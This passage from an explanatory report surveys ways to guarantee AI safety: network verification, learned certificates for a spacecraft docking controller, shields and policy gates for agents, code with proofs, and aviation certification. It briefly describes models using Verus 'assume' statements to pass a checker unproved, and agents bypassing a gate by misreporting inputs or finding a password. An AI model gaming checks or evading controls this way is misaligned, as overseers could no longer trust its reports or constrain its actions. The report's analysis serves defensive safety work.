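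One remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem and recomputes the bounds for each part. If we split at x = 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 on the lower half and ReLU(0.5 − x) is at most 0.5. On the upper half, ReLU(0.5 − x) is 0 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5. So y ≤ 0.5 on each half, which proves the property. A tool keeps splitting the parts it cannot settle until it has proved all of them, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the inputs, as here, if the network has few of them, but splitting individual ReLUs usually works better for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

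Linear bounds are another remedy. If z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25. Applying this bound to both ReLUs gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, because the x terms cancel. That proves the property without splitting. In deeper networks the errors in these bounds accumulate, so tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and process many parts at once on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, works this way.

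### Controllers that act over time

A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. If x_t is the state of the system at step t, π the controller and f the physics, then x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)). A verifier could prove a property over 50 steps by chaining together 50 copies of the network, but such chains soon become too large to handle, and the proof would not cover any later steps.

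Induction avoids the copies by proving something about a short sequence of states that could start anywhere. A k-induction proof that a system never becomes unsafe shows that its first k states are safe and that no k safe states in a row can lead to an unsafe one. A proof that fails with one value of k sometimes succeeds with a larger one. Suppose a controller alternates between states 0 and 1. State 2 would lead to 3, state 3 would lead to the unsafe state 4, and no state leads to 2. With k = 1 the proof fails because state 3 is safe and leads to 4, even though the controller never reaches state 3. With k = 3 it succeeds because a run of three safe states before state 4 would have to include a state that leads to 2.

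For physical systems, engineers more often look for a function that assigns each state x a number V(x), a little like its energy. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step, which shows that the system settles at the target. A barrier function is above some threshold in every unsafe state, but it starts below that threshold and never crosses it, which shows that the system stays safe.

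Suppose each step halves x, the starting values lie between −1 and 1, and x is unsafe at 2 or above and at −2 or below. The function V(x) = x² is at most 1 at the start, is at least 4 in every unsafe state, and falls to a quarter of its value at each step. V therefore never reaches 4, so two lines of algebra about a single step prove that the system stays safe over infinitely many steps.

Nobody can guess such a function for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn one. Ammann considers learned certificates promising because checking one is much easier than finding it. The network that proposes the function does not have to be reliable, provided that a sound verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space.

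### The spacecraft study

Mandal and colleagues used this method on a published challenge problem in which a 12 kg spacecraft has to dock with another one in two dimensions. The state consists of the spacecraft's position and velocity, and the controller sets two thrust forces of up to 1 newton each. The spacecraft must never exceed a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance, with n = 0.001027

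At 10 metres the limit is about 0.22 metres per second.

The initial simulations illustrate the trouble with testing. In 4,000 random runs for each size of controller, even small networks nearly always docked, but safety varied without any clear pattern. Among networks with two layers, one with 16 neurons per layer was safe in 30% of runs, one with 32 in 5%, one with 64 in 100%, and one with 200 in 92%. Even if all 4,000 runs were safe, that would show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in 1,300 is unsafe.

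For the proof they chose a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate network V with two layers of 30. The certificate has to meet three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

1. V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
2. Whenever V(x) ≤ β and the spacecraft has not yet docked, the next step lowers V by at least ε.
3. V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the spacecraft docks, so the spacecraft never reaches a state where V is α or more. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock.

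The researchers trained the controller and certificate together, then checked them with a verifier called Marabou. When Marabou found a counterexample, they added points near it to the training data and tried again, for up to 12 hours. The standard method succeeded only once in 25 attempts, for the smallest of five starting areas. They improved it by fixing V in advance for docked and unsafe states, so the network had less to learn. They also built large certificates out of smaller ones. A controller first learns to dock from a small area, and the next one only has to bring the spacecraft from further out into the region the earlier certificate covers.

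Their most ambitious result combined five controllers and covered a square reaching 11 metres from the target in each direction. The steps towards it were:

| Starting area (metres from target) | Certificates | Fastest (hours) | Mean (hours) | Slowest (hours) | Last stage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5 of 5 |
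| 9 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 11 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 5 of 5 |

The study highlights a time of 5.7 hours, but all its times somewhat understate how long a team starting from scratch should expect to spend. Each row adds the time for the last stage to the fastest successful time for each earlier stage, and leaves out the slower runs and the three failures at 3 metres.

The guarantee applies only to a simplified model of orbital motion in discrete time steps, so an engineer would have to show by other means that the real spacecraft follows that model closely enough. It also proves very little about how long docking takes. The researchers set ε to 10^−7, so the conditions alone would allow V to take ten million steps to fall by 1, although controllers of reasonable size typically docked in about 50 or 60 steps in the simulations. Still, it proves that a trained controller reaches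 its goal and stays safe from every starting point in the area.

### Proofs under randomness

Real systems face gusts of wind and sensor noise, so a certificate's value may not fall at every step. A supermartingale certificate only requires the value to fall on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use a version for rules about what must keep happening. Such a rule names two sets of states, A and B, and requires that a system that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. For a hospital robot, A might be the pharmacy and B the ward. The certificate W is never negative and follows these conditions, within a region that the system never leaves:

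- In A but outside B, the expected value of W falls by at least ε.
- Outside both sets, the expected value of W does not rise.
- In B, W may change in any way.

W works like a fuel gauge. Each visit to the pharmacy uses some fuel on average, only the ward can refill the tank, and the level cannot drop below zero. The robot would run out if it kept returning to the pharmacy without visiting the ward, so with probability 1 it does not do so.

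Their main result is that reinforcement learning already computes such a function. The value function V(s) is the total reward that an agent can expect from state s, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. Suppose the reward is 1 in B, and also in states from which the system will never visit A or B again, and 0 elsewhere. If the controller satisfies the rule with probability 1, and the average time it takes to reach a rewarded state from A has an upper limit, then

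W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate. With γ = 0.9, for example, a rewarded state in which the system stays for ever has a value of 10. The state one step before it has a value of 9, and the state two steps before it 8.1. So W is 1.9, then 1, then 0, and falls at each step as required.

This reward requires knowing which states the controller can never leave, which is hard to determine for a large system. Abate and colleagues also give a second reward design that requires only the specification. With either reward, the result goes further than the temporal-logic rewards of Hasanbeig and colleagues because the theorems also cover continuous states. It also goes further because the certificate applies to the controller an engineer has, even if it is not the best possible one.

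The experiments are much more modest than the theory. They use a small, finite grid world, and the researchers computed the value functions exactly by solving equations, which avoided the errors of learned value functions. An approximate value function may break the conditions somewhere, and a verifier would then have to find out where.

Few real systems meet a rule with probability exactly 1, so *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) proves a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches its target. Such a bound is closer to the failure rates safety engineers work with.

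### How far the proofs reach

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty by encoding logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables as networks. Each network can give a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and people have looked for a method like that for decades.

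Defenders of proof can reply that this concerns the worst case, and that the networks engineers build to control aircraft do not encode logic puzzles. Results from the annual neural network verification competition support them up to a point. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, and the contest grew to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

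That percentage does not apply to networks in general. A benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it, and some of the questions are easy. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the questions.

The sizes of the networks also vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions |
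|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

VGGNet16 is large, but 18 questions about one network are weak evidence that proofs work at that size. Whether proofs work also depends on how the network was trained. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained specially to make proofs easier. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 85.4% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60.3% that the label was right and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time on another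 14.3%, despite having almost 17 minutes per image. The two networks trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled fewer than 58% of the images correctly. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right on these photographs, so training for provability currently reduces accuracy considerably.

To allow for rounding errors, the competition used to accept a counterexample that broke the limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input has to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in a fixed version of the software. If the output meets its conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise, because their reference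 software rounds too.

An engineer can leave a margin larger than any likely rounding error, or use a tool that takes rounding into account. PyRAT's developers say it does this on ordinary processors. A margin should be enough for a network that nobody has tampered with, but not for networks like those Szász and colleagues built to fool verifiers, so a regulator would also need to know where a network came from.

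Verifiers have bugs as well. The competition takes away 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and eight of the 13 tools still had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One tool had 955, mainly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. α,β-CROWN had one. The true number could be higher, since for most questions nobody knows the answer in advance. If every tool wrongly claims a proof, the organisers have nothing to compare it with. (Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code. It had no recorded wrong answers.)

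The lasting remedy would be for each tool to produce a proof certificate with its verdict, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools do this, accepting that a network is "verified" means trusting a large and complicated program, even though proof was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Large language models

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a large language model. The smallest model in the Tülu 3 experiments has 8 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as VGGNet16. Researchers have started on the problem, though. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle presents it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

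The closest benchmark is safeNLP, which covers two chatbot safety tasks, detecting when a user is asking if they are talking to a machine and detecting when a medical query could lead to harmful advice. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. Each input region is the smallest box that contains the lists for many rewordings of one sentence. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

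This is a proof about language, but it does not cover the language model itself. If someone phrases the question in a way the designers did not think of, the language model could place it outside the box, where the proof no longer applies. The guarantee therefore still depends on a sample of sentences.

Proving something useful about the language model itself is difficult, and size is only part of the reason. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof could in principle cover them all at once, as the proof about y covered infinitely many values of x, but it would also need a formal statement of what the model must not do. "Never gives harmful advice" is not a formal statement, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that formalising it would require a very detailed model of the world, since the same advice may help one person and hurt another.

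The remaining replies all accept a weaker or narrower guarantee. One proposal, from the work on safeNLP, is to use small verified networks as filters in front of larger models, but this protects only against what the filter was built to recognise. A competing tool, NNV, offers a statistical method that handles large networks better, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows the proof to concern a system's output instead of the system itself. This is far more practical for a language model because the model's size no longer matters.

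## The case for checking every output with a small trusted program

A developer can check a model's outputs without understanding the model, by running a small program on each one before it takes effect. If the program is correct and nothing can bypass it, safety no longer depends on the model. The program can be short enough for engineers to read in full and perhaps prove correct.

The program's requirements depend on the kind of output. To check a physical action, it needs a model of how the world will respond. To check a request to other software, it may need only a list of rules. Code or mathematics can come with a proof for the program to check.

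### Braking in time

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a formal safety rule. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. Once a second, a neural network chooses whether to hold the speed or brake. At speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s, so it can still stop in time. The shield works out where each action would leave the car one second later:

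| Action | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 50 − 20 = 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | Blocked |
| Brake | 50 − 17.5 = 32.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | Allowed |

The shield blocks holding speed because a collision would then be unavoidable, though it would not happen within that second. Even with full braking after that second, the car would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

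After two seconds of braking, the car has slowed to 10 m/s with 20 m left. The shield now allows the network to hold the car's speed for a second, because that would leave 10 m, exactly the distance the car needs to stop. The shield intervenes only when an action would make the situation unrecoverable, and its calculation uses no information about the network.

### Computing a shield

Few systems have a safety condition as simple as v²/10. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method that starts from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and everything those actions could lead to. It can leave out whatever has no bearing on safety, such as the temperature or a delivery drone's destination. An algorithm then works backwards from the accidents:

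1. Mark every unsafe state, such as those in which the drone has hit a building.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the drone does, the environment could respond in a way that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

From any unmarked state, the drone can stay safe forever if it takes the right actions. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

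In their example, a drone flies over a grid of cells with buildings to the east and a wind from the south-west. In a cell next to the buildings, flying east takes the drone into a wall, and flying north may do so too, because the wind can push it north-east. The algorithm marks that cell, then more distant cells from which repeated gusts could force a crash in two or three steps.

The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states. Such environments can still be fairly simple, since ten quantities with ten possible values each already give ten billion states.

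A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield prevents bad events but doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. For example, a drone could satisfy a rule against hitting buildings by never taking off.

### Allowing some risk

This kind of shield is deterministic: it treats the wind as an opponent that always does its worst. If any sensor might fail at any moment, such a shield may find no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield uses the chance of each outcome instead. It allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The lowest achievable risk from a state s is

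x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The value of x is 1 in unsafe states, and x_0 is 0 everywhere else. The designer must choose a limited number of steps because rare failures become likely over a long enough period.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. They looked 20 steps ahead and set the limit ε to 0, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. With ε at 0, the drone took a long detour round a building and earned a lower reward. With the other two limits, it flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with no shield.

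### During training or only in use

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions, including dangerous ones, to find out what they do. A penalty for crashing makes crashes rarer, but only after some have happened. A deterministic shield in place from the start prevents them altogether, provided its model is right.

In another simulation, Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone might try to collide with it. With the shield, the learning drone never crashed and reached good performance much sooner than the unshielded one, which eventually earned about as much reward after many crashes.

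Shielded training has drawbacks. Because the shield prevents collisions, the agent does not have to learn to avoid them, and removing the shield later could be dangerous. If the shield replaces the agent's action, the training algorithm has to credit the reward to the action the drone performed. Otherwise the agent learns that its dangerous choice worked well. A strict shield can also prevent exploration that would have led to better behaviour.

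A company can instead add a shield after training, even to an agent it bought from someone else. But that agent wasn't trained with a shield, so it might keep choosing an action that the shield blocks.

### Shielding only where it is needed

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much time it takes to check every action in two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions. In Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way to a target using only its own sensors.

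The researchers trained more than 250 agents on each task and kept the five best. The five Particle World agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs on which each behaved unsafely. A shield stopped all the collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions but multiplied computing time by 31 to 40.

Their remedy combines the shield with the kind of proof that engineers use on trained networks. A sampling program first divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the network behaves safely throughout each region that looks safe. Where it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe ones. In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, which another program merged into fewer, larger ones so that the agent could quickly check whether it was in one.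 The shield runs only there. The proofs took about two hours per agent, and the results for the five agents on each task were:

| Task | Extra time, full shield | Steps on which the guided shield ran | Extra time, guided shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31.1–40.0× | 28.6–44.5% | 13.1–21.5× | 40.7–64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.3–61.7% | 1.5–3.6× | 20.5–71.1% |

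To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for Mapless Navigation and relied on sampling alone, so the largest saving, 71.1%, comes without a formal guarantee. The multiples look alarming because they compare the shield with small networks that run very fast. The same check would add little to the response time of a language model that takes several seconds to answer.

A guided shield also lacks a full shield's ability to work with any network, because it depends on proofs about a particular network. An engineer has to repeat those proofs after retraining. Such proofs cannot yet be produced for large language models, so their shields would have to stay on.

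### Policy gates for software agents

A software agent acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, issue a refund or delete a file. A policy gate is a set of executable rules that allow or block each call before it runs. The simplest gates check the rules in order and apply the first one that matches.

Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool that companies use to control access to their systems. A shop could write these rules in it for a customer-service agent:

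```rego
package shop

default decision := "block"

decision := "block" if {
    input.account.frozen == true
} else := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.amount <= 100
}
```

The first rule blocks every call that concerns a frozen account. If that rule does not match, the second allows refunds of up to £100. The default blocks everything else, including a refund of £150 and calls to any other tool. If the first two rules were swapped, customers with frozen accounts could get refunds.

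Even these few lines contain a mistake. If a request lacks the "frozen" field, the first rule does not match and the second allows the refund. A safer version would allow refunds only when the field is present and false. An engineer can find a fault like this by reading the rules and trying a few requests, and can fix it without retraining the agent.

For the gate to work, the shop's own systems also have to supply the amount and the account status. Otherwise the agent could get a refund approved by misreporting them. The gate has to be the only route to the payment system too, because an agent that found a password for issuing refunds directly could bypass the rules.

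A gate like this is much easier to build than a shield because it needs no model of what happens next. For the same reason, it can enforce a limit on refunds but cannot work out whether a refund will lead to trouble later. (Developers can also use a gate's verdicts as a reward in training.)

### When checked actions still do harm

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment. Suppose the road is wet and the car's brakes slow it by only 3 m/s every second. From 20 m/s it now needs about 67 m to stop, so at 50 m a collision is already unavoidable. The shield's model still uses 5 m/s every second, so it allows braking as a safe action. A second later it calculates that the car needs 28.9 m and has 31.5 m, so it still detects no problem. The error shows up after two seconds, when 16 m remain and the calculation gives 19.6 m. The car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.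 The crash would be worse if a camera missed the obstacle, because the shield would then not intervene at all.

Engineers can reduce these risks by measuring braking on wet roads and adding a second sensor that works differently from the camera. They can also build in a margin. A shield that always assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s² would have kept the car safe, but it would also make a car on a dry road start braking 67 m from an obstacle when 40 m would be enough.

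Such margins lead to over-blocking. If the shield keeps stopping a car for no visible reason, the owner may switch the shield off. A shop may raise its refund limit if the gate refuses too many genuine requests. Allowing a small, stated risk can help, as it did for the drone. A software gate can also pass doubtful requests to a person instead of blocking them, although someone who gets hundreds a day may stop reading them carefully.

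Blocking an action is useful only if the system has something safe to do instead. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and hands control to a trusted backup while recovery is still possible. In a well-known version called Simplex, the backup is a simple, already verified controller. Simplex replaces the whole controller, whereas a shield corrects single actions. If the car's backup is full braking, stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m. A monitor that checks once a second must therefore take over when less than 60 m remain, because the car would travel another 20 m before the next check.

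When a system has already left the safe region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the least risk. Neither is always safe. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and an insulin pump that stops may harm the patient. The choice is easier for software agents, because doing nothing and asking a person is often harmless. But doing nothing is harmful if an agent has taken money out of one account and the gate then blocks the payment into another.

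Harm can also build up from steps that each pass the check. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes four choices between action A, which is safe, and action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%. Before each step, the shield calculates the risk of taking B now and A from then on. This risk is always 10%, so the shield allows B every time. An agent that takes B four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

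A shield that keeps track of past risks would allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues chose not to build theirs this way, because such shields are hard to compute and they block an agent because of dangers it has already survived. Deterministic shields do not have this problem, since every step must leave the agent in a state from which it can stay safe forever.

The shop's gate has the same weakness, because ten refunds of £100 to one customer would all pass. Adding the day's earlier refunds to the request and limiting the total would fix that. Combinations of different tools are harder to check. An agent might be allowed to read the customer list and to send email, yet it should not email the list to a stranger. A rule could block outgoing email once the agent has read private data, but somebody has to think of each combination in advance.

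Because of these weaknesses, the case for a shield is strongest where the rule is simple, the physics is well understood and the system can stop safely. So far the evidence comes mostly from small simulations. Könighofer and colleagues describe the applications to robots and self-driving cars as first steps.

### Programs that come with proofs

If a model's output is a program, a person can write the specification, and the model can write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the program and proof together. Checking requires a model of the physical world only if the specification refers to the physical world.

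Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, with the specification that the result must equal n(n + 1)/2. The program contains a loop that adds one number at a time. To prove it correct for every n, the model supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time round: after i numbers, the total is i(i + 1)/2. The checker confirms that this holds at the start, where both sides are 0. It then confirms that adding the next number preserves it:

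i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

When the loop ends, i equals n, and the specification follows. The model also has to show that the loop ends, for instance by showing that fewer numbers remain after each pass. Checking the invariant is routine even when finding it takes ingenuity.

Models can write code with proofs in several languages. Dafny has a built-in verifier that fills in many routine steps. Verus adds proofs to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Lean can express both programs and proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications in all three and asked for code with proofs. Models scored lower in Lean and Verus than in Dafny. The researchers attribute the lower scores in Lean mostly to training that concentrated on mathematics, and those in Verus partly to machine-level details such as numbers too large for the computer to store.

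Later systems let the model read the checker's error messages and try again. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) does this for Dafny, and *P³* (2026) has the model plan a Lean program and its proof together. *KVerus* (2026) writes proofs for large Rust codebases, in which one function depends on many others.

| Language | Task | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | code and proof | 82.2% | *A benchmark for vericoding* |
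| Dafny | missing proof steps for 782 existing programs | 92.7% | Breen and colleagues |
| Verus | code and proof | 44.2% | *A benchmark for vericoding* |
| Verus | proofs within large code collections | 51.0% | *KVerus* |
| Lean | code and proof | 26.8% | *A benchmark for vericoding* |
| Lean | code and proof for 189 textbook-style tasks (Verina) | 74.6% | *P³* |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but Verina gives a rough idea of progress. According to *WybeCoder* (2026), the best model in an earlier evaluation produced acceptable proofs for only 22.2% of Verina's tasks, with 64 attempts at each. Task difficulty matters just as much. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that older models could pass 70% on an earlier Verus test, while a newer model with a similar set-up reached only 20% on proofs about real systems software.

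Users never receive the rejected programs, so these rates measure the models' usefulness. The safety of the accepted programs depends on the checker and the specification. *KVerus* gives some evidence of usefulness outside benchmarks. It verified 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, an operating system's memory manager, although KVerus's developers still want people to review the proofs.

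A checker can also accept code that has not been fully proved. In Verus, a programmer can write "assume" before a statement to make the checker take it as true without proof. This helps with unfinished work, but a model can use it to skip the hard part of a proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements, and general facts that rested on unverified functions, hid weak specifications while the tool still reported the code as verified. A developer can block the obvious cases with a second exact check that rejects any submission containing "assume", and can list every remaining assumption for a person to review.

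A program can meet its specification and still be useless. *P³* mentions programs that were accepted despite exponential running time, because the specification set no limit on it. If a program doubles its work with every extra item, a list of 60 items takes about 10^18 steps, or more than 30 years at a billion steps a second. Breen and colleagues found that verification and ordinary run-time tests measure different things, so a careful developer would use both.

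All this assumes that somebody has written the right specification. *WybeCoder* reports that when models had to write it themselves, in the 161-problem benchmark CLEVER, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that strong models have also found errors in the specifications that came with CLEVER and Verina.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

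The largest trial of this idea so far has been in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing and that it is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs".

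Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results in the company's 722 manuscripts have a Lean proof. OpenAI had published a much smaller set two months earlier, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped to formalise those proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. With the 722 manuscripts, checking did not keep up with the model's output.

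Errors soon appeared in the unchecked part. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true share with errors could be much higher because few people had had time to read them. A proof checker rejects any proof that depends on a wrong sign, without taking up a mathematician's time.

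Human readers cannot easily make up for missing machine checks. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

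However, Lean's checker verifies only what is written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to turn the proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, so the checker accepted the theorem even though the original proof was still false.

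They found similar mismatches in the solution that OpenAI had announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not confirm the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs.

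This hardly matters to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, because they can read the formal statement, run the checker and ignore the paper. But an engineer who built something on the paper's four-derivative bound would be relying on a claim that the Lean proof does not establish.

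## The case for certifying by process and statistical evidence

Aviation regulators approve safety-critical software by examining how its developers built it, how thoroughly they tested it and how they will monitor it in service. Regulators do not require a mathematical proof of the software or a program that checks every output. Proofs and exact checks can be part of the evidence, but people still have to judge whether the requirements are right and whether the tests resemble real flights.

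Regulators now want to extend this approach to machine learning, but their existing rules fit it badly. Those rules assume that engineers decide in advance what the software should do in each situation and then write code to do it, which is not how a neural network gets its behaviour.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the software standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. How much it requires depends on the design assurance level, which engineers set by working out the worst effect a failure could have:

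| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Much higher workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Slightly higher workload | 26 | No set share of the code |
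| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The work starts with written requirements, such as warning the crew whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Engineers break these down into more detailed requirements and then into code, and they record which requirement each piece of code serves, which is called traceability. Every requirement needs code that carries it out and tests that confirm it, and the engineers must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, regulators also look at how the software behaves with failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data.

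Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The warning depends on two conditions, so three tests matter:

| Test | Below 500 feet | Descending fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which no warning sounds, so test 1 and either of the others are enough. Level A needs all three, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

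Engineers measure coverage mainly to find problems they didn't expect. Suppose a programmer added a line that silences the warning when the wheels are down, and no requirement mentions it. The tests come from the requirements, so they probably never run that line, and the coverage report shows a gap. The engineers then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

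### Full coverage from one test

A coverage report is almost useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The code mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results, and it runs the same lines whatever the input.

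A network that detects other aircraft in camera images may fail to recognise gliders if its training images contained none. That fault lies in the weights, not in any line of code, so a test with one photograph of an airliner would run every line without revealing it.

Traceability breaks down too. An engineer can trace the code that multiplies numbers to a requirement to multiply them correctly. But a requirement to detect a glider two kilometres away can't be traced to any particular weight, and nobody can tell by reading the weights whether the network meets it. DO-178C can still help to show that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network has learned to detect the glider.

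### What testing can show

A company could instead test the finished system until it has enough evidence that failures are rare. The trouble is how much testing that takes. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is

(1 − p)^n

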